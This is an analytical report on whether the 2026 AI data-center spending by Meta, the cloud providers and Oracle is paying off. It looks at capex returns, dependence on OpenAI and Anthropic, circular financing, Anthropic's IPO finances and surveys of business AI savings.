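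Any rental business Meta had in the third quarter could have brought in at most about $1.1 billion. That was Meta's revenue from everything except advertising and its glasses and headsets, and it was less than 2% of the company's total. It included business messaging on WhatsApp, subscriptions, and fees from a service launched in the summer that lets other companies' software use Meta's Muse Spark model. AWS took in $46.0 billion in the same quarter.

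Meta was also renting capacity from cloud companies. Those deals and its equipment orders added $107 billion to its contractual commitments in the first quarter. In July, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Meta would buy computing power while considering selling it. Zuckerberg replied that there was nowhere near enough computing power to meet demand, and that it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit.

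The option to rent out spare computing capacity reduces Meta's risk, but it is most valuable when computing is scarce. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Meta would probably be looking for customers at the same time as other companies with underused data centers.

### What Meta's own measurements show

| Quarter of 2026 | Ad revenue growth | Growth in ads shown | Growth in price per ad | Capex | Free cash flow |
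|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 19% | 12% | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second | 27% | 14% | 12% | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | 26% | 10% | 14% | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026) also reports the third-quarter figures for ads and prices, which are encouraging for Meta. Prices rose faster even as growth in the number of ads slowed. This fits the claim that each ad was working better, but it would also fit scarcity, since advertisers were competing for a supply of ads that was growing more slowly.

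Meta has more direct evidence from comparing new AI systems with old ones. The usual method is to give a random group of users the new system and compare them with users still on the old one. Meta said some of its results came from tests or pilots, but for most it reported only the gain.

The gains vary widely. In the first quarter, ranking improvements increased the time people spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by 10%. An ad model that uses more computing power when a conversion looks likely raised conversion rates by 1.6% on the main parts of Facebook and Instagram. In the second quarter, a combination of new models produced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. But Meta's largest single improvement to Reels ranking raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%.

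These results are good evidence that AI improves Meta's products, but they don't show the return on a data center. They compare new software with old, and some of the new software might have run on machines Meta already owned. The percentages cover different products and types of ad, so they can't be added together. A 15.7% rise in conversions doesn't mean 15.7% more revenue, because advertisers may keep part of the benefit instead of spending it all on higher bids. Meta also chooses which results to publish.

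Meta's automated advertising tools, called Advantage+, had annualized revenue of more than $75 billion in the second quarter. That figure counts all the advertising sold through the tools, including much that businesses would have bought anyway, so it is not the measure of AI revenue that investors want.

### How much growth would have come anyway

Zuckerberg argued in July that Meta's advertising growth showed "these AI investments are paying off". Growth alone can't prove that, because Meta's total revenue was already growing 22% in the second quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025), before most of the equipment it bought that year could have had much effect. A year later, revenue was growing 28%, or 27% without currency effects.

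The table gives a rough estimate of how the return on Meta's 2025 capex, which was roughly $70 billion, depends on the growth Meta would have had without the new capacity. It uses the same split, asset lives and 30% running costs as the hypothetical $10 billion site, although Meta assumes a slightly shorter life for most of its servers. It attributes all revenue growth above the assumed rate in the third quarter of 2026 to the 2025 spending.

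| Assumed growth without the new capacity | Extra revenue per year | Return on $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 billion | 21% |
| 15% | $23 billion | 11% |
| 20% | $12 billion | about 0% |
| 22% | $8 billion | −4% |

If Meta would have grown 15% anyway, the spending earned a reasonable return. If it would have grown 20%, the spending earned almost nothing.

There are good reasons to assume a rate below 22%. Growth tends to slow as a company gets larger, and Meta's daily users increased by only 3%. AI equipment that Meta had bought earlier also contributed to the 22%. Growth in advertising at Amazon and in search at Alphabet also slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, though each company had its own problems. However, Meta had started showing ads in more places, including WhatsApp and Threads, which would have added revenue even with older AI.

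A rate of 15% to 20% seems plausible, which would put the return from advertising between zero and 11%. Some of the $70 billion paid for training models whose products had barely started to earn money, so this range doesn't measure the return on the whole budget. Meta could narrow the range by publishing the results of a long test in which some users stayed on older, cheaper models.

Excluding the cost of a legal settlement, Meta's operating profit in the third quarter was $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $9 billion annualized. That is 13% of 2025 capex, compared with 16% for Alphabet and 20% for Amazon by the same method. This method attributes all of Meta's profit growth to the data centers, which is generous, but it also deducts the rising cost of AI researchers, whose work may raise profit later.

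The 2026 budget requires more revenue to pay off. At $140 billion, it would need to bring in about $44 billion a year for a 10% return, or about 17% of Meta's expected 2026 revenue.

### Cash, headsets and outside money

Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, about 9% more than a year earlier, while capex rose 80%. The legal settlement explains little of the cash shortfall, because Meta will pay the states over about a decade.

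Meta also spent some of the money on another long-term project, Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. The division lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $0.4 billion. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reports that Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Without Reality Labs, Meta's free cash flow would probably still have been positive. Skeptics can also point to the division as a precedent, because Meta has used advertising profits to cover its losses for years.

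Meta did not sell new shares in the second quarter, despite the June report that it might. It raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt, bringing the total to $83.7 billion, according to Meta (2026). It also bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

In July, Meta announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. It had already made a similar arrangement with another investment company, Blue Owl, for a site in Louisiana. In such ventures, outside investors pay part of the construction cost.

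A share sale became easier to arrange in October. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that Meta planned to create a class of publicly traded non-voting shares in January 2027. Meta could use them for investment, acquisitions and employee pay without changing its voting structure. New shareholders would still take part of future profit, as with Alphabet's share sale.

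### The July and October results

Meta's second-quarter revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion, but costs rose 55% and operating profit fell 8%. Ortutay (2026) attributed the decline in net profit to legal expenses and severance pay for recent layoffs. Without those two items, operating profit would have risen 9%, still much more slowly than revenue.

Meta's shares fell in after-hours trading on July 29. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* called the reaction excessive. Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, credited AI with improving engagement and ad targeting, but also noted the growing infrastructure budget. Microsoft reported the same evening, and its shares rose sharply the next day. Both companies were spending heavily, but Microsoft had fast-growing cloud sales and plenty of free cash flow, while Meta's free cash flow was less than $1 billion.

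Investors were more forgiving in October. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on October 21, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion, but billions in settlements* (Gerut, 2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts by more than $1 billion, and Meta had just released Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, one intended to compete with the most advanced models.

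Yet free cash flow had turned negative, and operating profit had fallen 37% to $13.0 billion. The drop in profit came from a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen 11%, but costs would still have grown 36%, faster than revenue. Hours before the results, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties in a separate privacy case, though Meta planned to appeal.

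Alphabet's record fall came eight days later, after its search growth slowed. Investors seem to have tolerated negative cash flow at Meta because the business paying for the data centers was still growing fast.

### S&P's negative outlook

On Friday, October 30, S&P Global Ratings, which judges how likely companies are to repay their debts, changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, meaning that it might lower Meta's rating within two years. It kept the rating at AA-, its fourth-highest grade. A one-step cut would still leave Meta firmly among the borrowers that rating agencies consider safe, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

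S&P was worried about Meta's leverage, its debt relative to its earnings. Estrada (2026) reports in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending* that S&P expected this ratio to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1.0 as early as 2027, above the limit for Meta's current rating. The main cause was Meta's data center leases. Leasing can keep a project out of capex, but S&P counts lease commitments toward leverage.

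| S&P forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $140 billion | more than $225 billion | $252 billion |
| Free operating cash flow | −$22 billion | −$71 billion | −$39 billion |

The three deficits total $132 billion, more than the $90.3 billion in cash and securities that Meta held at the end of June. S&P's cash measure is probably stricter than Meta's. By Meta's measure, free cash flow was still $11 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so fourth-quarter free cash flow would have to be minus $33 billion to match S&P's forecast.

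S&P also considered Meta's ability to earn money from AI "more limited than that of its peers", because cloud companies can lease computing power to AI labs and other businesses. Meta depends on better advertising and on new products such as its Muse assistant, and S&P found it unclear when revenue from these would outgrow their costs. A Meta spokesperson replied that AI was already increasing engagement and bringing businesses better returns. Meta's test results support that reply, but it doesn't address when the new products will cover their costs.

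## OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle: whether the largest customers can pay

The cloud companies can lease computing power to AI labs, an advantage over Meta that depends on whether the labs can pay. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion of that and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for $671.5 billion. Microsoft is third with $70.9 billion. The totals use the stated value of each contract, including upper limits that a buyer may never reach.

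### The labs' share of each backlog

Dividing the labs' known contracts by each company's latest backlog gives a rough idea of how much the labs matter.

| Company | Backlog | Contracts with the labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion (reported October 2026) | about $300 billion, OpenAI | about 45% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion (end of September 2026) | about $295 billion, mostly OpenAI | up to 44% |
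| Amazon | $578 billion (end of September 2026) | about $248 billion, both labs | up to 43% |
| Alphabet | $514 billion (mid-2026) | at least $121 billion, Anthropic | about 24% |

Oracle's share is an estimate from *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dubitsky is a harsh critic of Oracle's finances, but his figure agrees with AIStockWire's total for the contract. The shares for Microsoft and Amazon are upper limits, because the labs have already used some of the computing power they ordered.

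The estimate of Alphabet's share is based on the minimum payments in Anthropic's November 2 filing, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists by supplier. It could be too high, because Anthropic amended its Google contract as late as October, or too low, because Anthropic expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about two-fifths of the four backlogs combined.

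The contracts differ in how easily a lab could get out of them. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, even if it uses less. It owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. OpenAI has made no comparable public filing. AIStockWire found no document that states whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

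Even a contract with no exit clause is worth only what the customer can pay. If a lab ran short of cash, its suppliers would have to accept less or claim the money alongside other creditors.

### Oracle's contract and its debt

Oracle depends on OpenAI for almost half of its backlog, and it has much weaker credit than the other three. Dubitsky writes that S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade and six steps below Meta's. He puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion and its binding leases and equipment orders at another $300 billion, which is about as much as OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle.

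Oracle expects only 13% of its backlog, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year, according to *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026). It has to build before most of the revenue arrives, and investors' worries about how it would pay for the construction contributed to the 35% fall in its shares in June.

Suppose Oracle borrows at 6% to cover the whole cost of the hypothetical $10 billion site described earlier, then rents the site to OpenAI.

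| | OpenAI pays in full | OpenAI pays 30% less | OpenAI starts a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.1 billion | $2.2 billion | none |
| Running costs | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | none |
| Depreciation | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Interest | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Profit or loss for the year | $0.4 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$1.8 billion |

A one-year delay at a finished site would wipe out almost five years of profit but wouldn't reduce the backlog, because OpenAI would still owe the full amount. Investors watching only the backlog could miss the problem. A price cut would reduce both the backlog and future revenue. Oracle's debt would stay the same in either case.

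Suppose OpenAI's $300 billion contract brought Oracle $60 billion a year for five years. If OpenAI paid 30% less and Oracle's costs didn't change, Oracle would have $18 billion less each year. That is more than half of the $30 billion in free cash flow that Oracle is aiming for in the fiscal year ending in May 2029.

These examples assume that Oracle can't find another tenant. In 2026 it probably could. But, as with Meta's spare capacity, tenants would be scarce if weak demand for AI had caused OpenAI's trouble.

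Oracle responded to its critics on November 20 by announcing that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. It had raised the money by selling shares and bonds in November, and also counted on financing from its suppliers (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). The company called any media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong" before they were published (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026).

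The funding makes it more likely that Oracle will finish the data centers. But it doesn't help OpenAI pay for them, and borrowed money makes Oracle more dependent on those payments. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

Lenders were still nervous in November. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico had traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. On November 12, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount per year, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a default risk of about 5% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because insurance sellers charge extra for taking it on.

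Dubitsky thinks the rating should be six steps lower, deep in junk. That is hard to reconcile with the $20 billion Oracle raised the same month. Investors knew by then that Oracle depended on OpenAI, but some bondholders argue that they hadn't been told enough when they bought their bonds. In early December, a Manhattan judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). The ruling doesn't mean the accusation is true, but the next phase of the case could force Oracle to reveal a figure it has never published.

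### Circular financing

Several suppliers also own part of the labs, which raises the question of whose money the labs are spending. In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends with the supplier. Here is a simple case:

1. A cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab. It has exchanged cash for an investment of equal value, so it reports neither revenue nor a loss.
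2. The lab spends the $10 billion on the cloud company's servers. The company gets its cash back and reports $10 billion in revenue. If providing the service costs $6 billion, it also reports a $4 billion profit.
3. New investors then buy shares in the lab at a price 50% higher. The cloud company's stake is now worth $15 billion, and it reports a $5 billion gain.

The cloud company has now reported $9 billion in profit, although it has $6 billion less cash than when it started and no user of AI has paid anything. If the lab fails, the company writes off its $15 billion stake, which leaves it with a loss of $6 billion over the whole period, equal to the cost of providing the service.

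If instead the lab uses the servers to build a product that businesses buy, it can pay the next bill from its own sales. The investment then works like ordinary supplier finance, in which a manufacturer helps a customer buy equipment and the customer pays from what the equipment earns. The supplier's revenue is misleading if investors treat it as independent demand when the supplier's own money covers much of the bill.

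One way to judge a deal is to compare the supplier's investment with the lab's spending commitment.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's investment | Lab's commitment | Investment as a share of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | up to $50 billion | about $138 billion | up to 36% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | up to $25 billion | at least $110 billion | up to 23% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to $5 billion | $30 billion when announced | up to 17% |

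The table's two investments in Anthropic come from a list of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the table leaves out older investments. In each case, most of the money to pay the supplier has to come from elsewhere. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is the most circular, and Amazon borrowed part of its investment. Nvidia, which sells chips to Microsoft, also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic alongside Microsoft. Together, the two companies could have covered half of the $30 billion Anthropic promised to Microsoft.

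OpenAI also has close ties to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examined OpenAI accounts in which nearly half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is more unusual. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on November 20. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that interest on the loans would be added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Lending to a customer is normal, but without regular interest payments, Broadcom could take longer to notice if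 Anthropic was struggling.

Amazon and Google are also exposed to Anthropic as shareholders. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their combined stake at about 28%, worth more than $300 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, both companies would lose a large customer and much of the value of their investment at the same time.

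### Whether the labs earn enough

Skeptics argue that the backlog depends on a few labs that spend more than they earn, so the labs need new investment, which may stop. The contracts confirm that the backlog depends on a few labs, although Alphabet relies on them less than the other companies do.

In June, the evidence on spending mostly favored the skeptics. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. But the company had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow overall, according to PitchBook (2026). Anthropic had 37 cents of annualized revenue for every dollar of capital, and OpenAI had 16 cents.

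Anthropic's finances looked better in its IPO filing of October 26. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reported that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic had committed to much of its computing capacity in advance, so these costs grew more slowly than its sales.

A week later, Anthropic added its third-quarter results, and Nolan (2026) compared them with the second quarter's in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

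| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Those costs as a share of revenue | about 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue still grew very fast, by 47% in three months, although lower prices and contract discounts reduced it by about $600 million between the two quarters. More worryingly, computing costs grew 77%. If both rates continued, computing would cost more than Anthropic's revenue within three quarters. Anthropic blames expensive short-term rentals and expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity. This is plausible during a shortage, but long-term contracts are harder to escape if demand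 falls.

Anthropic's operating loss is a poorer guide to its business than its costs are, because the loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes both the charges and stock-based pay, which uses no cash but is still a cost to shareholders.

Anthropic's net loss is even less useful because it consists mostly of an accounting charge. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, including a $94 billion charge related to financing agreements. Most of the third-quarter loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. When a lab becomes more valuable, it may therefore report a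 charge while an investor such as Amazon reports a gain.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had arrived at the higher figure by adjusting OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI does not count such sales of its own models.

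The lower number therefore didn't mean that OpenAI had lost customers. Investors still sold shares in companies that depend on it. During trading that day, CNBC reported that Oracle was down 6% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was down 8%. The reaction made some sense, because OpenAI can't pay its bills with money that a cloud partner keeps. If OpenAI's $730.4 billion of contracts were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $73 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized revenue. Many of the contracts may well run for less than ten years.

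### Whether the labs still need new investors

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic still appeared to need a lot of outside money. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially for an IPO. The selling that month raised the possibility that investors would lose interest before either lab went public.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83, and the banks then used their option to sell another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) reported total proceeds of $119.5 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, their second day of trading.

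Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of the shares, or 22% of the total. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the amount Anthropic could later request under an existing financing agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion, so it mostly brought money forward. But outside investors supplied more than three-quarters of the total, so the offering did not depend mainly on suppliers funding their own sales.

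Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these amounts are more than three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following 12 months, before counting any revenue. Anthropic doesn't need to raise more money soon, so the skeptics' third premise no longer holds for it in the near term.

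Anthropic's computing commitments total $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The amount due before the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter. To keep these commitments at 58% of revenue, Anthropic's sales would have to grow a little over 10% a quarter through 2030. If sales grew only 5% a quarter, the commitments would take 98% of revenue, leaving almost nothing for salaries or extra computing.

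Growth of 10% a quarter is far below Anthropic's latest rate of 47%, but it would have to last more than four years. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and says in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

OpenAI has no public offering, so the case that it can pay is weaker than Anthropic's. Amazon's promised investment helps, but OpenAI's commitments are much larger than its sales, and most of the payment dates are not public. Oracle therefore faces more risk than Amazon or Google, which have commitments from Anthropic, a better-documented and better-funded customer.

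The labs' ability to pay still depends heavily on their own customers, who have promised to spend far less than the labs have. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, but its backlog at the end of June was only $10.8 billion, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

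## Whether businesses that buy AI get their money's worth

Many businesses that buy AI can cut back at short notice, so the data centers pay off in the long run only if AI is worth its price to these customers. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* argued in spring 2026 that hyperscalers' budgets make sense only if productivity gains eventually reach the companies that buy cloud services. Meta is a partial exception because it earns its return mainly from advertising.

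### Bain's survey and the complaints about cost

In a June 7 article, Ben Berkowitz of Axios wrote that chief executives and even Microsoft were calling AI too expensive, and that AI was paying off much less than companies had expected. The article appears in prorevnews' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The claim about disappointing payoffs came from Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, a survey of 951 companies in nine sectors, including technology, retail, healthcare and insurance. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bain finished the survey in April and questioned executives at companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Bain compared the companies' target cost reductions with their actual ones. The table covers companies that measured their savings.

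| Cost reduction | Aimed for it | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 25% | about 40% |
| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |

A company with $100 million of costs might have aimed to save $15 million and saved only $6 million, which is a large miss but still a saving. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% of companies saved more than 10%, slightly more than the share that saved less. Some coverage made the results look worse. In a Yahoo Finance interview that Bain published as *Companies Are Spending More on AI Even as Returns Fall Short* (2026), the host said that 50% of companies had saved 10% or less.

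The study is also weaker evidence about the latest AI than the headlines suggested. Bain covered a long series of automation programs, including older software that follows fixed rules, and companies had measured their savings by April. Many of those savings must have come from tools much less capable than those on sale in June.

For hyperscalers, the survey's findings about budgets matter more than the missed targets. 90% of the companies were still increasing their budgets, this time for AI agents. But 44% planned to pay for new AI partly with savings from earlier automation, and those savings had been smaller than expected. Bain called this "a circular bet with a structural leak", and The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026) brought the phrase to investors. The company that saved $6 million instead of $15 million has to find another $9 million for its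 next program or buy less.

Bain partly blames the shortfall on business plans that assumed agents would work alone. Only 7% of companies used fully autonomous agents, while 38% required a person's approval. Among companies that met their savings targets, 50% gave agents at least some freedom to act without approval, compared with 38% of those that missed them. But companies may give agents more freedom because the agents already work well, so the comparison doesn't prove that fewer approvals would save more money.

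The complaints about cost often came from companies that were using more AI than they had planned. Uber reportedly spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then limited what employees could spend. Axios also cited a May survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which only 26% of 204 US executives said they could fully see what it cost them to run AI. Rahsaan Shears of KPMG said clients were going through their budgets faster than expected.

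Uber's overspending gave its AI suppliers extra revenue and suggests that programmers wanted the tools, but it doesn't show that the work they did with the tools was worth the money. The spending limit also shows how quickly a customer can stop that revenue from growing.

### Later surveys of companies and workers

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations between May 4 and June 8 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). Thirty-seven percent said AI had contributed at least something to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Yet 44% said their organization was expanding AI across the whole business, up from 38%.

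Asking companies only whether AI affected their profit can miss progress, because a company whose gain grows from 1% of profit to 4% answers yes both times. But the share reporting large gains didn't grow either. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, the same as a year earlier.

In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Payroll is a large cost for most companies, so the smaller-than-predicted number of workforce reductions helps explain why AI's effect on profit was still small.

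Individual workers were much more positive, with 80% of respondents who used AI in their jobs saying it had made them more productive. Both results are opinions rather than measurements. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and few executives can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that changed during the year.

Survey results on AI use also differ. In December 2026, Fortune reported US Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI daily at work in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year.

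Daily use of AI at work has grown steadily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put it at 10% in August 2025, based on a web survey of 23,068 employees, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* put it at 13% in February 2026. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. New daily users can't explain growth that fast, so much of it probably came from existing users who used far more AI, and some from customers who switched from rivals.

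### Why use, savings and spending can point different ways

Some of the differences come from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau counts businesses, and most businesses are small. If three firms with five employees each don't use AI and a fourth with 85 employees does, only a quarter of the firms use AI, but 85% of the employees work at a firm that does. In Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 47% of US employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their employer had introduced AI tools, and one in five didn't know whether it had.

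The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of those with jobs used generative AI for work, but its use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. It saved an estimated 2.2% of hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use.

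Those savings average about two hours in a 40-hour week for people who use AI. If they are real, they are worth about $4,900 a year for an employee who costs $100,000, while a $30-a-month subscription to an AI assistant costs $360 a year. A basic subscription can therefore be a good purchase even if workers overestimate their savings several times over.

The hyperscalers' whole budget is harder to support this way. If American employers spend $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits, saving 2.2% of working time would be worth $330 billion a year. The hyperscalers' 2026 capex needs $226 billion in annual revenue, so providers would have to collect about two-thirds of that benefit to cover it. Two budgets of that size would take more than all of it. Sales outside the United States, advertising and consumer products would help, but American workplaces alone can't support several years of spending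 at this pace unless AI saves much more time than it did in May.

Saving time also doesn't automatically lower costs. *Cost Advantage with Applied AI* (2026), by BCG, another consulting firm, argues that AI mainly lets people produce more, and that companies have to deliberately reorganize work before they save money. Bain gives an example from Amazon's finance department, where an AI tool cut the time needed to process a change in value-added tax rules from 26 minutes to two. If the department handled 1,000 changes a year, it would save 400 hours, about a fifth of one full-time job. That isn't enough to cut a position, so employees would probably spend the time on other work, and costs wouldn't fall.

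Research by the consulting firm Accenture, discussed in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, found that changes to how companies work lagged behind their adoption of AI. AI may also save time in only some parts of the job. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

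Competition can also hide a gain from AI. If every insurer uses AI to cut its costs by 5% and lowers its prices to match, profits stay the same, but any insurer that stopped paying for AI would fall behind the others. Businesses may therefore keep buying AI even if it doesn't raise their profits, although they may resist higher prices for it.

High spending does not prove a return either, since companies can buy AI because they expect benefits later or fear being left behind. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organization to invest more in AI over the next year, but only 37% saw any effect on profit. Michael Chui of McKinsey wrote that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, much like office software. That would make revenue from chatbots fairly secure, even if nobody could show how much chatbots earn for the companies that buy them.

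### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

The best-documented gains are in programming. In 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and developing code, rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in the programming language Rust, with help from Copilot. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing updates during the work, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

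AI agents wrote most of the code. The job took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Toub estimated that before agents, it would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

The cost comparison assumes a team of five engineers at $300,000 a year each, the rate that The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* assumes in pricing an older migration. It also assumes that Toub's colleagues spent one engineer-year in total.

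| Way of doing the work | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Team of five for one year | $1.5 million |
| Team of five for two years | $3.0 million |
| Tokens and three weeks of one engineer | about $137,000 |
| The same, plus one engineer-year from colleagues | about $437,000 |

On these assumptions, the rewrite with agents cost between 5% and 29% of what a team would have cost. The colleagues' time greatly affects this estimate. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer, although teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. A Distinguished Engineer such as Toub probably also costs far more than $300,000 a year, but over three weeks the difference adds little to the total.

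Toub's estimate of a year or two can't be tested directly because nobody did the same project without agents, and he works for the company that sells Copilot. But an older project makes his estimate plausible. In 2021, the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of code from one language to another, with about ten engineers and an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. GitHub's rewrite produced more than eight times as much code, although lines of code are a crude measure and agents may write more of them than people would.

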